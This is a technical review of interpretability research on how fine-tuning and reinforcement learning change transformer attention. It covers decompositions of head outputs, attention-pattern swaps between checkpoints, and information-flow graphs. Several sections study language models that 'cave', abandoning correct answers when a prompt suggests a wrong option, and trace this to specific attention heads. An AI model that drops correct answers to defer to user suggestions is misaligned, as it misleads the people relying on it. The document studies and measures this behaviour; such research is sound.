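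Gao and colleagues tested chat models on isolated sentences, with or without a short request, and not on conversations like those in Vicuna's training data. The small distances they found may not apply to a chat model in ordinary use. Li and colleagues tested each model on the task it had just learned, where a larger change is more likely. Both results could be right for the texts each group used.

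The choice of measure could account for much of the disagreement, even if the underlying changes were similar, because each measure misses or exaggerates different changes. None of the studies above applied all these measures to the same pair of models, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

### Where "near-identical" is a measured result

The clearest case is the comparison between clean and noisy fine-tunes, in which the attention patterns of individual heads differ very little. This result covers only two fine-tuned models that share a base, on three fairly narrow tasks.

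The best evidence on how instruction tuning changes a base model's attention patterns is the comparison of LLaMA with Alpaca at both sizes and with Vicuna at 7B. It supports the conclusion that layer averages change only slightly on short English sentences. Gao and colleagues caution that a distance below their reference is not necessarily negligible, and their method cannot rule out large changes in single heads.

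The results for Llama-2-7B are less clear because a KL divergence range of 0 to 1 nat includes both negligible and substantial changes. Near 0, the attention rows are nearly identical, but at 1 nat the tokens that the base model attends to keep only about 37% of their weight, as a geometric average. The retrieval results cover recent styles of chat training, including reinforcement learning. They show that the same heads do the copying, but they don't show that those heads' full attention patterns match.

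None of these studies reports how much each head's whole attention pattern differs between a raw pretrained model and a chat model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with a second training run as a baseline. The claim that the patterns in two such models are nearly identical is therefore still an assumption.

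## Why near-identical attention maps can hide different information flow

Even if a base model and its fine-tuned version had exactly the same attention patterns on every text, their heads could still write different information, because a head's output depends on both its attention weights and the vectors those weights multiply.

### Splitting a change in a head's output

Consider one head and one current token. Let $A_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$ in the base model, and let $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be what the head would write if it attended only to that token. The base model's output is $h = \sum_j A_j u_j$. A prime marks the fine-tuned model. Adding and subtracting $\sum_j A'_j u_j$ gives

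$$h' - h = \underbrace{\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, u_j}_{\text{attention}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j A'_j\, (u'_j - u_j)}_{\text{content}}$$

This is exact. Zou and colleagues used the same split for their gate heads, but they compared two runs of one model, so the content could change only through the head's inputs. Between two models, the OV circuit can change as well. With $M = W_O W_V$,

$$u'_j - u_j = \underbrace{(M' - M)\, x_j}_{\text{OV weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{M'\,(x'_j - x_j)}_{\text{inputs}}$$

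The OV part is non-zero when fine-tuning changes what this head does with the information it reads. The input part is non-zero when earlier layers have written something different at token $j$. Cosine similarity, KL divergence and the other distances between patterns compare only $A$ and $A'$, so they detect neither change.

A small example shows how much they can miss. Two source tokens are visible, and the second contributes nothing.

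| | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| $u_1$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| $u_2$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Head output | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) |

The attention rows have a cosine similarity of 1, and every divergence between them is zero. The outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.

Either part of the content term could be responsible. If $x_1$ is $(1, 0)$ in both models, fine-tuning may have rotated the OV circuit by 90 degrees. Or the OV circuit may pass its input through unchanged in both models, while an earlier MLP in the fine-tuned model writes $(0, 1)$ at the first token instead of $(1, 0)$. This change in $x_1$ can leave the head's attention the same, even though the key depends on $x_1$. If the key weights are $(1\;\;1)$, for example, both versions of $x_1$ have a key of 1. In a real model, the key has 64 or 128 numbers and the residual stream has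 thousands, so $x_j$ can change in most directions without affecting the key. Adding the same amount to every score in a row also leaves the softmax output unchanged.

If fine-tuning updates only the MLPs and the value and output weights, the first layer's attention patterns cannot change, even though its heads' outputs can.

In the looped transformers that Wu and colleagues studied, the same attention pattern led to different answers when the team combined it with values from different runs.

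*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a less controlled case, in which a model sometimes uses a word despite an instruction to avoid it. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention when the model went on to use it and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads may still have attended differently.

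### The split depends on the order

The first formula changes the attention weights while the base model's content is still in place, then changes the content under the new weights. Changing the content first gives a different split of the same total:

$$h' - h = \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, u'_j + \sum_j A_j\, (u'_j - u_j)$$

Suppose the weight on one token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the length of its vector grows from 1 to 3 with no change in direction, and no other token contributes. The length of the output then rises from 0.5 to 2.7, an increase of 2.2.

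| Order | Due to attention | Due to content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention first | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Content first | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Attention accounts for 18% of the increase in one order and 55% in the other. The difference is the interaction $\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)(u'_j - u_j)$, which comes from both changes together. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which traces differences between two runs, divides the interaction equally, so its result is the average in the last row. If OV weights and inputs count as separate changes, there are six orders to average over.

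The order doesn't matter when the attention weights are identical, because the attention term and the interaction are both zero, but it does matter in experiments that swap attention patterns between models. Putting the base model's pattern into the fine-tuned model tests the change in attention with the fine-tuned content, and the opposite swap tests it with the base content. The two swaps can therefore have effects of different sizes without either result being wrong.

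### When a small difference matters

The effect of a change in attention depends on the vectors $u_j$ that the attention weights multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of these vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. In that head, giving 2% of the attention to the token with the longest vector adds as much to the output as giving 26% to the token with the shortest.

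With attention sinks, different attention maps can produce similar information flow. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more attention BERT's separator token received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens). A head could therefore move a large share of its attention from one sink to another with little effect on its output.

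They also found that BERT reduces the influence of common words mainly through the lengths of their vectors. Rarer words had longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Fine-tuning could make a whole class of words more or less influential by changing their vector lengths, with little change in the attention patterns.

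Small differences can also add up over layers. Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the two models' residual streams at one position after layer $\ell$. Each layer adds the differences in what its components write:

$$\delta^{\ell} = \delta^{\ell-1} + \sum_h (h' - h) + (\text{MLP}' - \text{MLP})$$

If each of 32 layers adds a difference of length 0.01, the total difference has length 0.32 when they all point in the same direction and about 0.057 when they are at right angles to one another. Each difference also alters the inputs of later layers, which may amplify or cancel it.

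Adler and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such errors need not grow steadily. They replaced each head's attention with its average weight for every pair of token types, then fed each layer's output into the next. For the 1,000 most common token types, they compared the predicted average vectors with the real ones. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last. It sometimes rose from one layer to the next, which can happen when the residual stream grows faster than new errors accumulate. However, the test compares averages over many texts, so it does not rule out that a small error could change the answer to a single prompt.

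Averaging can itself hide a difference, because attention and content may vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_j u_j] = \mathbb{E}[A_j]\,\mathbb{E}[u_j] + \mathrm{Cov}(A_j, u_j)$$

Suppose a token's vector is 1 in half of the texts and 0 in the other half. One model gives the token a weight of 0.9 when the vector is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0, while another does the opposite. Both have an average weight of 0.5, but their average outputs are 0.45 and 0.05. In Pythia models of three sizes, Adler and colleagues could replace all attention with its average early in training without increasing the prediction error. This stopped working around the time induction heads formed, as attention became correlated with the values it moved. An average attention map therefore doesn't fully describe even the average behaviour of a fully trained model.

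### Different patterns, same output

Two attention patterns can also differ greatly without changing a head's output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows when this is possible.

Let $n$ be the number of tokens that the current token can attend to, and let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are $u_1, \ldots, u_n$. An attention row $a$ produces the output $aT$. Adding $e$ to the row leaves the output unchanged and the row valid if

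$$eT = 0, \qquad \sum_j e_j = 0, \qquad a_j + e_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j$$

All the softmax weights are positive, so a small enough $e$ always meets the last condition. The other two have a non-zero solution exactly when the matrix $[T, \mathbf{1}]$, which is $T$ with an added column of ones, has a rank below $n$. Every $u_j$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ numbers, so this rank is at most $d_v + 1$. Other attention rows with the same output must therefore exist whenever

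$$n > d_v + 1$$

Alternative weights are guaranteed to exist only when the text is at least two tokens longer than the head dimension. People often summarise this condition as a text longer than the head dimension, which omits the extra token needed because the weights must sum to 1. In a causal model, $n$ is the token's position, so the guarantee begins at token 66 for heads of dimension 64 and at token 130 for heads of dimension 128. Alternatives can still exist in shorter texts if the vectors are suitably related. For example, when two tokens have the same $u_j$, any division of attention between them gives the same result.

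The smallest general case has a head dimension of 1 and three tokens. If their value vectors are 0, 1 and 2, the attention rows $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$ both give an output of 1, even though the cosine similarity of the rows is only 0.70 and 40% of the attention has moved to different tokens.

In long texts, most possible changes to an attention row don't affect the head's output. With 1,000 visible tokens and a head dimension of 128, there are 999 independent ways to change a row while keeping its sum at 1, and at least 871 of them leave the output the same. Changes from fine-tuning aren't random, so we can't conclude that 87% of a real change is harmless. There is also little room for such changes when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the other weights can't go below zero.

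The proof also leaves out how a head computes its attention weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the number of dimensions in the key vector matters. The scores are dot products with keys that have few dimensions, so a head may be unable to produce some of the alternative rows of weights.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of each row that cannot affect the output, and call the rest *effective attention*. In BERT, whose heads have dimension 64, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. Raw attention to the separator token peaks in the middle layers, but effective attention has no such peak. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from vector lengths.

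Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so KL divergence does not apply to them. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes efficient attention, a version whose weights do form a probability distribution. Neither version isolates attention from content when comparing two models. Effective attention depends on $T$, so it can differ between models whose raw patterns are identical.

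### Is attention an explanation?

A dispute that began in 2019 was about the same gap between attention and output. It mostly involved text classifiers built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a hidden state. An attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, with a single row of weights for the whole text, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction. Researchers often presented the words with the highest weights as the reason for the prediction.

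In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37, versus 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. They also deleted words one at a time and measured the effect on the prediction, which had a correlation of about 0.3 with attention.

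They also shuffled the attention weights. For one negative review, this changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. They often found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same prediction. The main exceptions were the medical notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably reveal the diagnosis.

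Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search separates the weights from the network that computes them. A trained model might never produce the alternative weights, and the search found new ones for every text separately. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the original one false. Their alternative was to train a complete second model $a$, the adversary, to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words:

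$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

$\hat y$ is a model's prediction and $\alpha$ is its attention row. TVD is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original model's. To test whether the adversary's attention was as informative as the original's, they used each set of attention weights in a simpler network that could not use context. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for $\lambda = 0.001$.

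| Task | Original model | Adversary | JS divergence of attention | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia notes | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

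The results partly support both sides. On three of the four tasks, the adversary was about as accurate as the original despite very different attention. On the diabetes notes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 also matched the original's score. But the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simple network, except on the anemia notes. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though the LSTM doesn't need them to predict accurately.

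Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation must be plausible to people or faithful to how the model reached the prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversarial model must also copy the original's mistakes, which limits how much it can differ. High divergence may also mean the adversarial model relies on another reasonable basis for the same prediction.

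For comparing two models, the adversary results are more relevant than the argument about the word "explanation", because they show that two trained classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. A large distance between attention patterns is therefore weak evidence of different behaviour. A transformer's many heads and layers probably give it even more ways to compensate for differences in attention.

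Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls would also be useful in a comparison of language models. They retrained the original classifier with eight random seeds, and on diabetes notes without the diagnosis, attention already varied a lot between seeds. They also trained classifiers with uniform attention. They dropped two news datasets where this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, since a difference in attention means little on a task that barely needs attention.

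Most of these experiments keep the predictions nearly fixed and vary the attention. The opposite question is whether two models with nearly identical attention patterns can make different predictions. The test with the simple network comes closest to answering it. On IMDb, that network had the same attention weights as the LSTM and very different content, yet scored almost the same. But both were trained on the same task, while fine-tuning usually trains a model to behave differently, so this result is no reason to expect two models with matching patterns to give the same answers.

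### What to measure instead

In **norm-weighted attention**, Kobayashi and colleagues replace each attention weight with the length of the vector it contributes, $\lVert A_{ij} u_j \rVert$. This removes most of the misleading weight on sinks. It also worked better than raw attention weights for finding which German word a translation model was using for each English word. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool that displays a head's attention map next to a map of its contributions, which can look much sparser.

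Lengths have no direction, however. In the example at the start of this section, the norm-weighted rows are $(0.9, 0)$ in both models, so this measure misses the change completely. It also gives large values to two contributions that cancel each other out. A better measure for comparing models is the length of the difference between the two contributions:

$$D_{ij} = \lVert A'_{ij} u'_j - A_{ij} u_j \rVert$$

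For the first token in the example, this is $0.9\sqrt{2} = 1.27$, which is larger than either output.

**Head outputs.** Comparing $h$ with $h'$ directly includes every change in what the head writes, whatever its cause. If the difference is large, the decomposition can then show where it comes from. Let $t_k$ be one of its terms, for attention, OV weights or inputs. That term's share of the change is

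$$\text{share}_k = \frac{t_k \cdot (h' - h)}{\lVert h' - h \rVert^2}$$

The shares add up to 1, and a negative share means the term opposed the overall change. They still depend on the order in which the changes are made, so it is best to average over orders.

Researchers should compare head outputs after multiplying by $W_O$, since the coordinates of the value vectors are arbitrary. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the value vectors but leaves the head's output the same. The comparison assumes that directions in the residual stream mean the same thing in both models. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two models trained separately.

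A change in a head's output may not affect the model's output. Later components may not use the directions that changed, or another head in the same layer may cancel the change out. Comparing the sum over all heads in the layer reveals cancellation, but not whether later components use the changed directions.

**Information-flow graphs.** A graph can extend the comparison from one head to the whole model. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat the residual stream at each position and layer as a node. The edges are the things that add to it: the vectors that heads bring from each position, the MLP output and the residual connection. If a node $y$ is the sum of incoming vectors $z_1, \ldots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is

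$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method builds the graph in three steps:

1. Run the model once and save its internal activations.
2. Start from the final vector that predicts the next token, and keep the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
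3. Repeat this for every node that the remaining edges lead to, down to the input.

Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 prompts, compared with a reported 8 minutes for a method that finds circuits by activation patching. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, the graph contained most of the heads that earlier patching experiments had found, along with several general-purpose heads that were active on almost every prompt. The general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences with three different names. Similarly, subtracting one model's edge importances from the other's on the same text would help find what fine-tuning changed.

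This method can also miss a change in content. In the two-token example, suppose the current token's own residual stream is $(1, 0)$. The sum is $(1.9, 0)$ in the base model and $(1, 0.9)$ in the fine-tuned one, but the head's edge has an importance of 47% in both. The graphs would differ only if the new information altered the edges in later layers.

The formula sets negative values to zero, so it can also ignore heads that remove information. If the residual stream is $(2, 0)$ and a head adds $(-0.9, 0)$, the head removes almost half of it and still gets an importance of zero. This could be a problem for copy-suppressing heads. The threshold can also turn a small difference in importance into a missing edge. If $\tau$ is 0.03, an edge with an importance of 0.031 in one model and 0.029 in the other appears in only one graph. Comparing the importances directly avoids this.

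Like an attribution graph, an information-flow graph treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't explain why they changed. It also doesn't test what happens when an edge is removed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, classifies information-flow routes as a non-causal method because they depend on the similarity between vectors. An edge can therefore have high importance even if the model would give the same answer without it.

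## Swapping attention patterns between checkpoints

The distance between two models' attention patterns shows that fine-tuning changed the patterns, but not whether the change affects the models' answers. Researchers can test this by running one checkpoint with the attention patterns of the other. If its answers move towards the other checkpoint's, the difference in attention affects them.

### How a pattern swap works

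The *donor* checkpoint supplies the patterns and the *receiver* uses them. Both must have the same architecture and read the same tokens.

1. Run the donor on a prompt and save the attention pattern of every head in the chosen layers, after the softmax.
2. Run the receiver on the same prompt, replacing its own patterns in those layers with the saved ones.
3. Let the receiver compute everything else itself, including its values, its MLPs and its patterns in other layers.
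4. Compare its answer with the answers both checkpoints give without a swap.
5. Exchange the two roles and repeat.

Only the attention weights come from the donor. The receiver never uses the donor's values, unlike in the KV-cache patches of Loos and Eberle.

Gupta and colleagues express the result as the share of the difference between the checkpoints that a swap moves. If $S$ is the average strength of a behaviour, then

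$$M = \frac{S(\text{receiver with donor's patterns}) - S(\text{receiver})}{S(\text{donor}) - S(\text{receiver})}$$

Suppose a misleading hint raises the probability of a wrong answer by 0.30 before RL and by 0.36 after it. If the increase is 0.34 when the earlier checkpoint uses the later one's attention patterns, $M$ is $(0.34 - 0.30) / (0.36 - 0.30) = 0.67$. The denominator is small, so an error of 0.01 in the swapped result would change $M$ by 0.17. $M$ is negative if the swap moves the receiver's result away from the donor's, and above 1 if it moves the result past the donor's.

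An $M$ near 1 means that the donor's patterns in those layers are enough to reproduce the difference, even with the receiver's own values and MLPs. The swap can't show whether fine-tuning changed the query and key weights in those layers or changed the input they receive from earlier layers. In the "Mary likes tea" example, doubling $W_Q$ made "tea" put 0.867 of its attention on "Mary". An earlier layer that adds $(0, 1)$ to the residual stream at "tea" has the same effect, because it also raises the query from 1 to 2 and leaves the key and value unchanged.

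An $M$ near 0 means the patterns in those layers don't reproduce the difference by themselves. Fine-tuning may have changed what the heads write, the MLPs, or attention in other layers. The new patterns may also matter only in combination with new content. Suppose fine-tuning raises both a token's attention weight and its content from about 0 to about 1, so the head's output also rises from about 0 to about 1. Giving the base model the new weight leaves its output at about 0, so $M$ is about 0. Giving the fine-tuned model the old weight removes almost all of its output, so $M$ is about 1. The swap is therefore worth running in both directions.

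### Cues, caving, readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues studied why language models give up correct answers. They used multiple-choice questions with and without a *cue*, which is added text that favours a wrong option but gives no real evidence for it. There were four main types:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
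- an earlier copy of the question with the wrong answer marked as correct

A model *caves* if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option when the cue is present. *Susceptibility* is how much the cue raises the probability of that option, so it also measures shifts too small to change the answer.

To find the heads responsible, the team replaced head outputs at the last prompt token with those from the uncued prompt. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the best eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the caving across all four cue types. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was more spread out, and patching eight heads reversed only 44%.

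They call a head a *reader* if its strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the cued option. A *writer* is a head whose patching reverses many answers but which usually attends most to other tokens. These labels are rough. A reader may attend to a letter because the model is already about to choose it, and a head that attends to an option's text instead of its letter would count as a writer. The main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, head 24 of layer 17, has the same index as the decision head from the persuasion experiments in Llama-3 8B.

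There is only weak evidence that readers pass information to writers, as their names also suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this only in Gemma-2-2b. When they patched three readers, 17 of 76 answers reversed, but only one did when they also held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 answers, and 3 with the writers' outputs fixed, so the writers pass on the effects of other heads too.

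### Swapping six middle layers

The swap compares the DPO checkpoint of a model with the RL checkpoint trained from it. Across five such pairs, from 7B to 70B parameters, susceptibility rose during RL in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.009 to 0.116. Eleven of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where RL changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model.

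Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in the six layers just below the lowest reader, which are layers 10 to 15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12 to 17 in OLMo-2-7B. They tested suggested-answer cues on questions set aside for this test, 57 for Tulu and 54 for OLMo. Each cell below gives $M$ for both directions, starting with the one where the RL checkpoint is the receiver.

| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
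|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Main writer's layer | 0.68, 0.64 | no separate layer |
| Middle layers and writer's layer | 0.88, 0.89 | no separate layer |
| Three reader layers | −0.29, −0.27 | 0.53, 0.52 |

The confidence intervals for the middle layers all exclude zero. Both checkpoints still answered the uncued questions correctly after the swap, so the swap didn't simply damage them. The results for the two swap directions agree closely, which suggests that, on average, the effect of the patterns depends little on which checkpoint's content they act on.

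In Tulu, the middle layers and the writer's layer seem to account for a total of 140% of the difference when swapped separately, but only 88% when swapped together. This makes sense if the layers are successive steps in one process. The donor's pattern in layer 17 already reflects what its middle layers wrote, so swapping in that pattern also carries over part of the middle layers' effect.

Swapping attention patterns in the three reader layers moved OLMo about half of the way to the donor, but moved Tulu away from it. OLMo may have moved toward the donor because its strongest head, which is in one of these layers, both reads and writes. It is unclear why Tulu moved away.

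### The controls

Swapping attention patterns in any six layers might change behaviour just by disturbing the model. Before the experiment, Gupta and colleagues therefore required that swapping the middle layers' patterns move behaviour more than twice as much as swapping those of the strongest control set with no middle or reader layers. Tulu failed this test. Some of its random control sets happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer, and swapping their patterns moved behaviour by 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference.

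The team then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, leaving out the middle, reader and writer layers. In both models and both directions, all 80 values of $M$ were between −0.3 and 0.3, which counts as no transfer under their rules.

The second set of controls is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from disturbing arbitrary layers. But it doesn't restore the original claim about Tulu, because one writer layer can move almost as much as the six middle layers. The team also found that layer 17 was important using the same questions as in the later tests, so those tests don't confirm it independently.

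The swap gave similar results with two more types of cue that were not used to choose the heads, an argument for the wrong option and a misleading pattern in earlier examples. The checkpoints differed measurably in three of the four combinations of model and cue, and in those three the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference. Of 48 control results, 45 were below 0.3 in size, but one in Tulu reached 0.47. The rule for the first run required every control to stay below 0.3. After that run failed, the team set a looser criterion for a larger run.

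Gupta and colleagues list the 13 preset rules that were not met across the whole project, but the log of the rules has no external timestamps.

### Queries, keys and values

A pattern depends on both queries and keys, so the team also swapped each separately in the middle layers. In a third experiment, they replaced the receiver's values with the donor's but kept the receiver's attention patterns.

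| Donor's contribution | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Keys | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Values | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Swapping queries and keys together had exactly the same effect as swapping the patterns, as expected. In OLMo, swapping the queries alone had nearly as large an effect as swapping the full patterns. In Tulu, the queries had the largest effect, but the effects of the keys and values were almost as large.

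The value results show that RL changed the content in these layers as well as the attention. Gupta and colleagues had expected values to have no effect, but in Tulu they did. Each row tests whether one change alone can shift behaviour, so the rows don't have to add up to 1.

To test whether the queries change in much the same way for every question, the team calculated the average difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last token, then added that fixed vector in each middle layer. In Tulu, this worked as well as swapping the real queries, with $M$ at 0.51 and 0.50 respectively. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. RL therefore seems to have shifted Tulu's queries in a largely constant direction. In OLMo, the fixed vector reproduced only 40% to 44% of the query effect, so more of the change depends on the question.

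### How different were the patterns?

Gupta and colleagues do not report an overall measure of similarity between the swapped patterns, such as KL divergence or cosine similarity. The result therefore can't show whether RL had changed the patterns substantially or whether nearly identical patterns caused different behaviour.

The closest measure is how often the reader heads attended most strongly to the cued letter. Between the DPO and RL checkpoints, this rose from 50.9% to 56.6% in Tulu and from 65.0% to 70.1% in OLMo. These changes are small, but they cover only three heads in each model, all above the swapped layers. The measure also counts only where attention was strongest, and it partly reflects which answer the model was about to give.

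The team used this measure in a second experiment that changed attention without copying patterns. To multiply the attention to the cue by a factor $\lambda$, they added $\ln \lambda$ to its scores before the softmax. They chose $\lambda$ without looking at the answers, so that one checkpoint's readers attended to the cued letter about as often as the other's. When they applied the factor only in the middle layers, $M$ was 0.97 and 0.99 in Tulu, and 0.75 and 0.92 in OLMo. Applying it in the control layers closed at most 43% of the gap in the readers' attention, so those layers don't provide a fair comparison.

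In Tulu, applying the factor only at the readers moved their attention to the intended level but had no useful effect, with $M$ at −0.04 and −0.09. In OLMo, $M$ was 0.36 and 0.37. An easily visible change in a few heads' attention can therefore have little effect on behaviour, even when those heads attend to the most relevant token.

Reducing attention to the cue could prevent caving, but it also removes useful information. In Gemma-2-2b, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 in every layer removed 75% of the caving that the cue added. When the cue pointed to the correct answer, the same change removed 76% of the accuracy that the cue added.

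### Changed weights or changed inputs?

Swapping patterns shows that attention matters, but not which weights changed it. To test the weights, Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into an aligned model. If training had built cue-following into those weights, caving should have fallen. In the SFT checkpoint of Tulu-3-8B, the caving rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. In Gemma-2-2b, it was 100% before and 95% to 99% after. Copying Tulu's key and value weights or a whole attention layer also made little difference.

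Copying layers 0 to 11 from Tulu's SFT checkpoint into the pretrained model raised caving from 21% to 90%. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57%. This suggests that much of the difference between the pretrained and SFT models comes from earlier layers, which change what the readers and writers receive.

Other experiments support the same explanation. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B rarely answers correctly in chat format, so it has few correct answers to give up. The team placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question in a fixed set of cued questions, without changing any weights. The model then answered with the cued option 62% of the time, up from 23%, and the readers attended most to the cued letter 11% of the time, up from 0%. The same text without chat roles raised these figures to only 33% and 2%. In another test, adding one fixed vector to the residual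 stream at layer 12 raised the share of cued answers from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model.

Training can have a similar effect even without examples of cue-following. LoRA fine-tuning on about 200 general assistant examples raised caving in the pretrained Llama model to 86–94%, compared with 80% for the SFT model on the same questions. Patching the same eight heads that worked in the instruction-tuned model reversed 54–73% of these answers. The heads were already present in the pretrained model, and ordinary fine-tuning made the model use them in chat format.

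Pretrained models are usually no less likely to cave than instruction-tuned ones. On plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B caved on 75% and 71% of questions, compared with 58% and 25% for the instruction-tuned versions. For OLMo-2-7B, the rate rose from 33% in the pretrained version to 43% in the instruction-tuned version, but this rise was not significant when the team scored generated answers.

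An attention head can therefore behave differently after fine-tuning because its inputs have changed, even if its weights explain little of the difference. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) gives an extreme example, an experiment that kept the query and key weights at their random initial values throughout training. Induction heads still formed, and the model came close to a standard transformer at language modelling. Training could shape attention only by changing the residual streams that those fixed weights were applied to.

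This explanation is plausible but unproven for the RL stage. The weight copies compare pretrained models with SFT or final instruction-tuned models, and mostly replace weights in readers and writers. The pattern swaps compare DPO with RL and work mainly through lower layers. A direct test would copy the DPO checkpoint's query and key weights for the six middle layers into the RL checkpoint. If susceptibility stayed high, the change in attention would have to come from the inputs to those layers.

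### Training a new model on old patterns

In a pattern swap, the receiving model has no chance to adapt to its new patterns. Researchers have also trained models from scratch with another model's patterns to test how much a model can learn from them.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) transferred attention patterns from a teacher model to a student model in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*. Both models divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. The teacher had learned to reconstruct missing parts of images. The student started with random weights and learned to classify ImageNet images, either using the teacher's attention patterns directly or learning to produce similar ones.

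| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 83.0% |
| Copy the pretrained teacher's patterns | 85.1% |
| Copy the patterns of a fine-tuned teacher | 85.6% |
| Learn to match the pretrained teacher's patterns | 85.7% |
| Fine-tune all of the teacher's weights | 85.7% |

Copying the pretrained patterns recovered 78% of the benefit of fine-tuning the whole teacher. Patterns from an untrained teacher reduced accuracy to 72.7%, so fixed patterns are not helpful in themselves.

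The students' internal representations differed from the fine-tuned teacher's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch did. Models can therefore share attention patterns and reach similar accuracy while their heads move very different content.

The benefit was smaller when the new images differed from the teacher's training data. On iNaturalist 2018, a set of plant and animal photographs, copying raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.8%, while fine-tuning all the weights reached 79.9%.

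Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested attention transfer from 20 teachers in 11 families of vision models. Seven families helped the student, but four left it worse than a student trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Those four included the widely used CLIP and DINOv2.

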